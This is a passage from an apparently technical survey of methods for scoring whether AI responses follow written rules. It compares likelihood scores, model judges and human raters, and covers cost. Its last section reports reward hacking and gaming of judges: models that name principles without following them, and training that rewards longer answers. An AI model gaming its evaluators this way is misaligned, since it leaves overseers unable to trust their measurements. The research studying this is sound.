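People usually preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, and outside law the judge nearly always agreed with the majority. The trained model's responses were closer in quality to those from prompted revision, and in that comparison both individual raters and the judge agreed with the majority much less often. Outside law, each percentage for the judge is uncertain because it comes from only 15 to 29 pairs.

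The researchers left the legal results out of their main analysis because they couldn't validate the judge's legal verdicts. Those verdicts also depended heavily on how many legal principles the judge was given. One trained model won 15.8% of comparisons with the original model when the judge was given a sample of 12 principles, and 48.7% when it was given all 53.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate any score can appear. Suppose half of the responses comply and each rater independently mislabels a fraction e of them. Two raters then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 80% agreement implies that e is about 0.11. A score with a true AUROC of A would have a measured AUROC of:

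0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (A − 0.5)

When tested against one rater's labels, a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.89, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.70 would measure about 0.65. Using the majority label from several raters reduces this gap if their errors are independent.

### The trade-off between probability and quality

Preference training can make a response's quality and its likelihood move in opposite directions. Rearranging the formula behind the implicit reward gives:

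log P_ref(y | x) = log P*(y | x) − reward(x, y) / β + log Z(x)

If the trained model is equally likely to write either of two responses to a prompt, the response with the higher reward must be less probable under the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the rewards differ by 0.5, that response's log-likelihood under the reference model is lower by 5.

The same trade-off holds for large samples of the trained model's responses to a prompt. The average of log P* approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, so a sample with a higher average reward has a lower average log-likelihood under the reference model.

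This result shows why the reference model's likelihood can be a poor guide to quality among the trained model's own responses. It doesn't mean that improbable text is usually good. Random words are improbable under both models, so the trained model almost never writes them. As with the implicit reward, the result is exact only for an ideally trained model, and the reward may measure something other than compliance.

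### Likelihood, judge and human on the same responses

At least three studies have compared a likelihood-based score, a model's judgment and human labels on the same responses. None of the human labels recorded whether a response followed a written rule.

| Study | What people judged | Likelihood and people | Judge and people | Likelihood and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Which chat response was better | People favoured low perplexity less than most judges did | GPT-4 often favoured its own response when people didn't | Most judges favoured low perplexity |
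| Ohi and colleagues | Quality of short texts | Not reported | Rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.48 | Judge's error correlated with likelihood at 0.17 to 0.43 |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether an answer was right | Reference-answer probability beat the judge | AUROC of 0.92 on mathematics, 0.69 on general questions | Not reported |

Yu and colleagues' result is the most favourable to token probabilities, but their method scores a known correct answer, which most rules don't have.

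Judges and likelihood scores can be compared indirectly on rules that a program can check. For a yes-or-no verdict, balanced accuracy equals AUROC if ties count as half, so GPT-5's balanced accuracy of 88% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. The likelihood scores that Heo and colleagues tested on similar rules had AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.63. However, the two tests used different responses, and the likelihoods came from much smaller models, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of a judge alone.

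An external judge isn't automatically better. Gemma 3 4B's equivalent AUROC was about 0.51, which is close to chance. GPT-5's advantage probably comes largely from its greater ability. When Zhou and Li used the same model for both scores, verdict probability beat weighted log-likelihood by only 5.5 percentage points, though their labels came from models.

### Cost, access and manipulation

A judge needs only the text of the response, so a developer can use a closed model that doesn't return token probabilities. Judging takes extra computing because the judge has to read the response again, once per rule if it checks rules separately. Wang and Xiong used the small Llama model as their judge to save computing, and merged similar rules until only 1% to 2% of the original list remained. Pombal and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the Claude models under only one of their four judging methods because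 of the cost.

In *Reflect*, grading and revising responses raised average token use from 742 to 3,717 with the 12-principle constitution, and from 159 to 591 with a simpler one covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Human ratings are more expensive. The human study paid each of its 162 participants at least $21 an hour, and each made only five comparisons.

Stating a rule in a response can raise the response's rule-conditioned likelihood ratio even if the response then breaks the rule, and similar wording may also mislead a judge. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned a model on revised responses and found that using it in their grading and revision procedure could give worse results than using an ordinary model. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to mention principles by name without following them, and so missed the violations when evaluating its own responses.

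Training against a judge can also reward longer answers. The models trained to critique and revise wrote final responses about twice as long as those from prompted revision. In comparisons where the trained model's response was no longer than the other, two of the three models still won about three-quarters of the time. The third won 45% of 62 comparisons, which is too few to distinguish a small advantage from a clear loss.

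Yes-or-no checks may be harder to exploit than a trained reward model's score. Wang and Xiong found less reward hacking (higher reward without real improvement) when they added their rule checks to the reward. The checks supplemented a trained reward model and required concise answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge alone would resist reward hacking over longer training.
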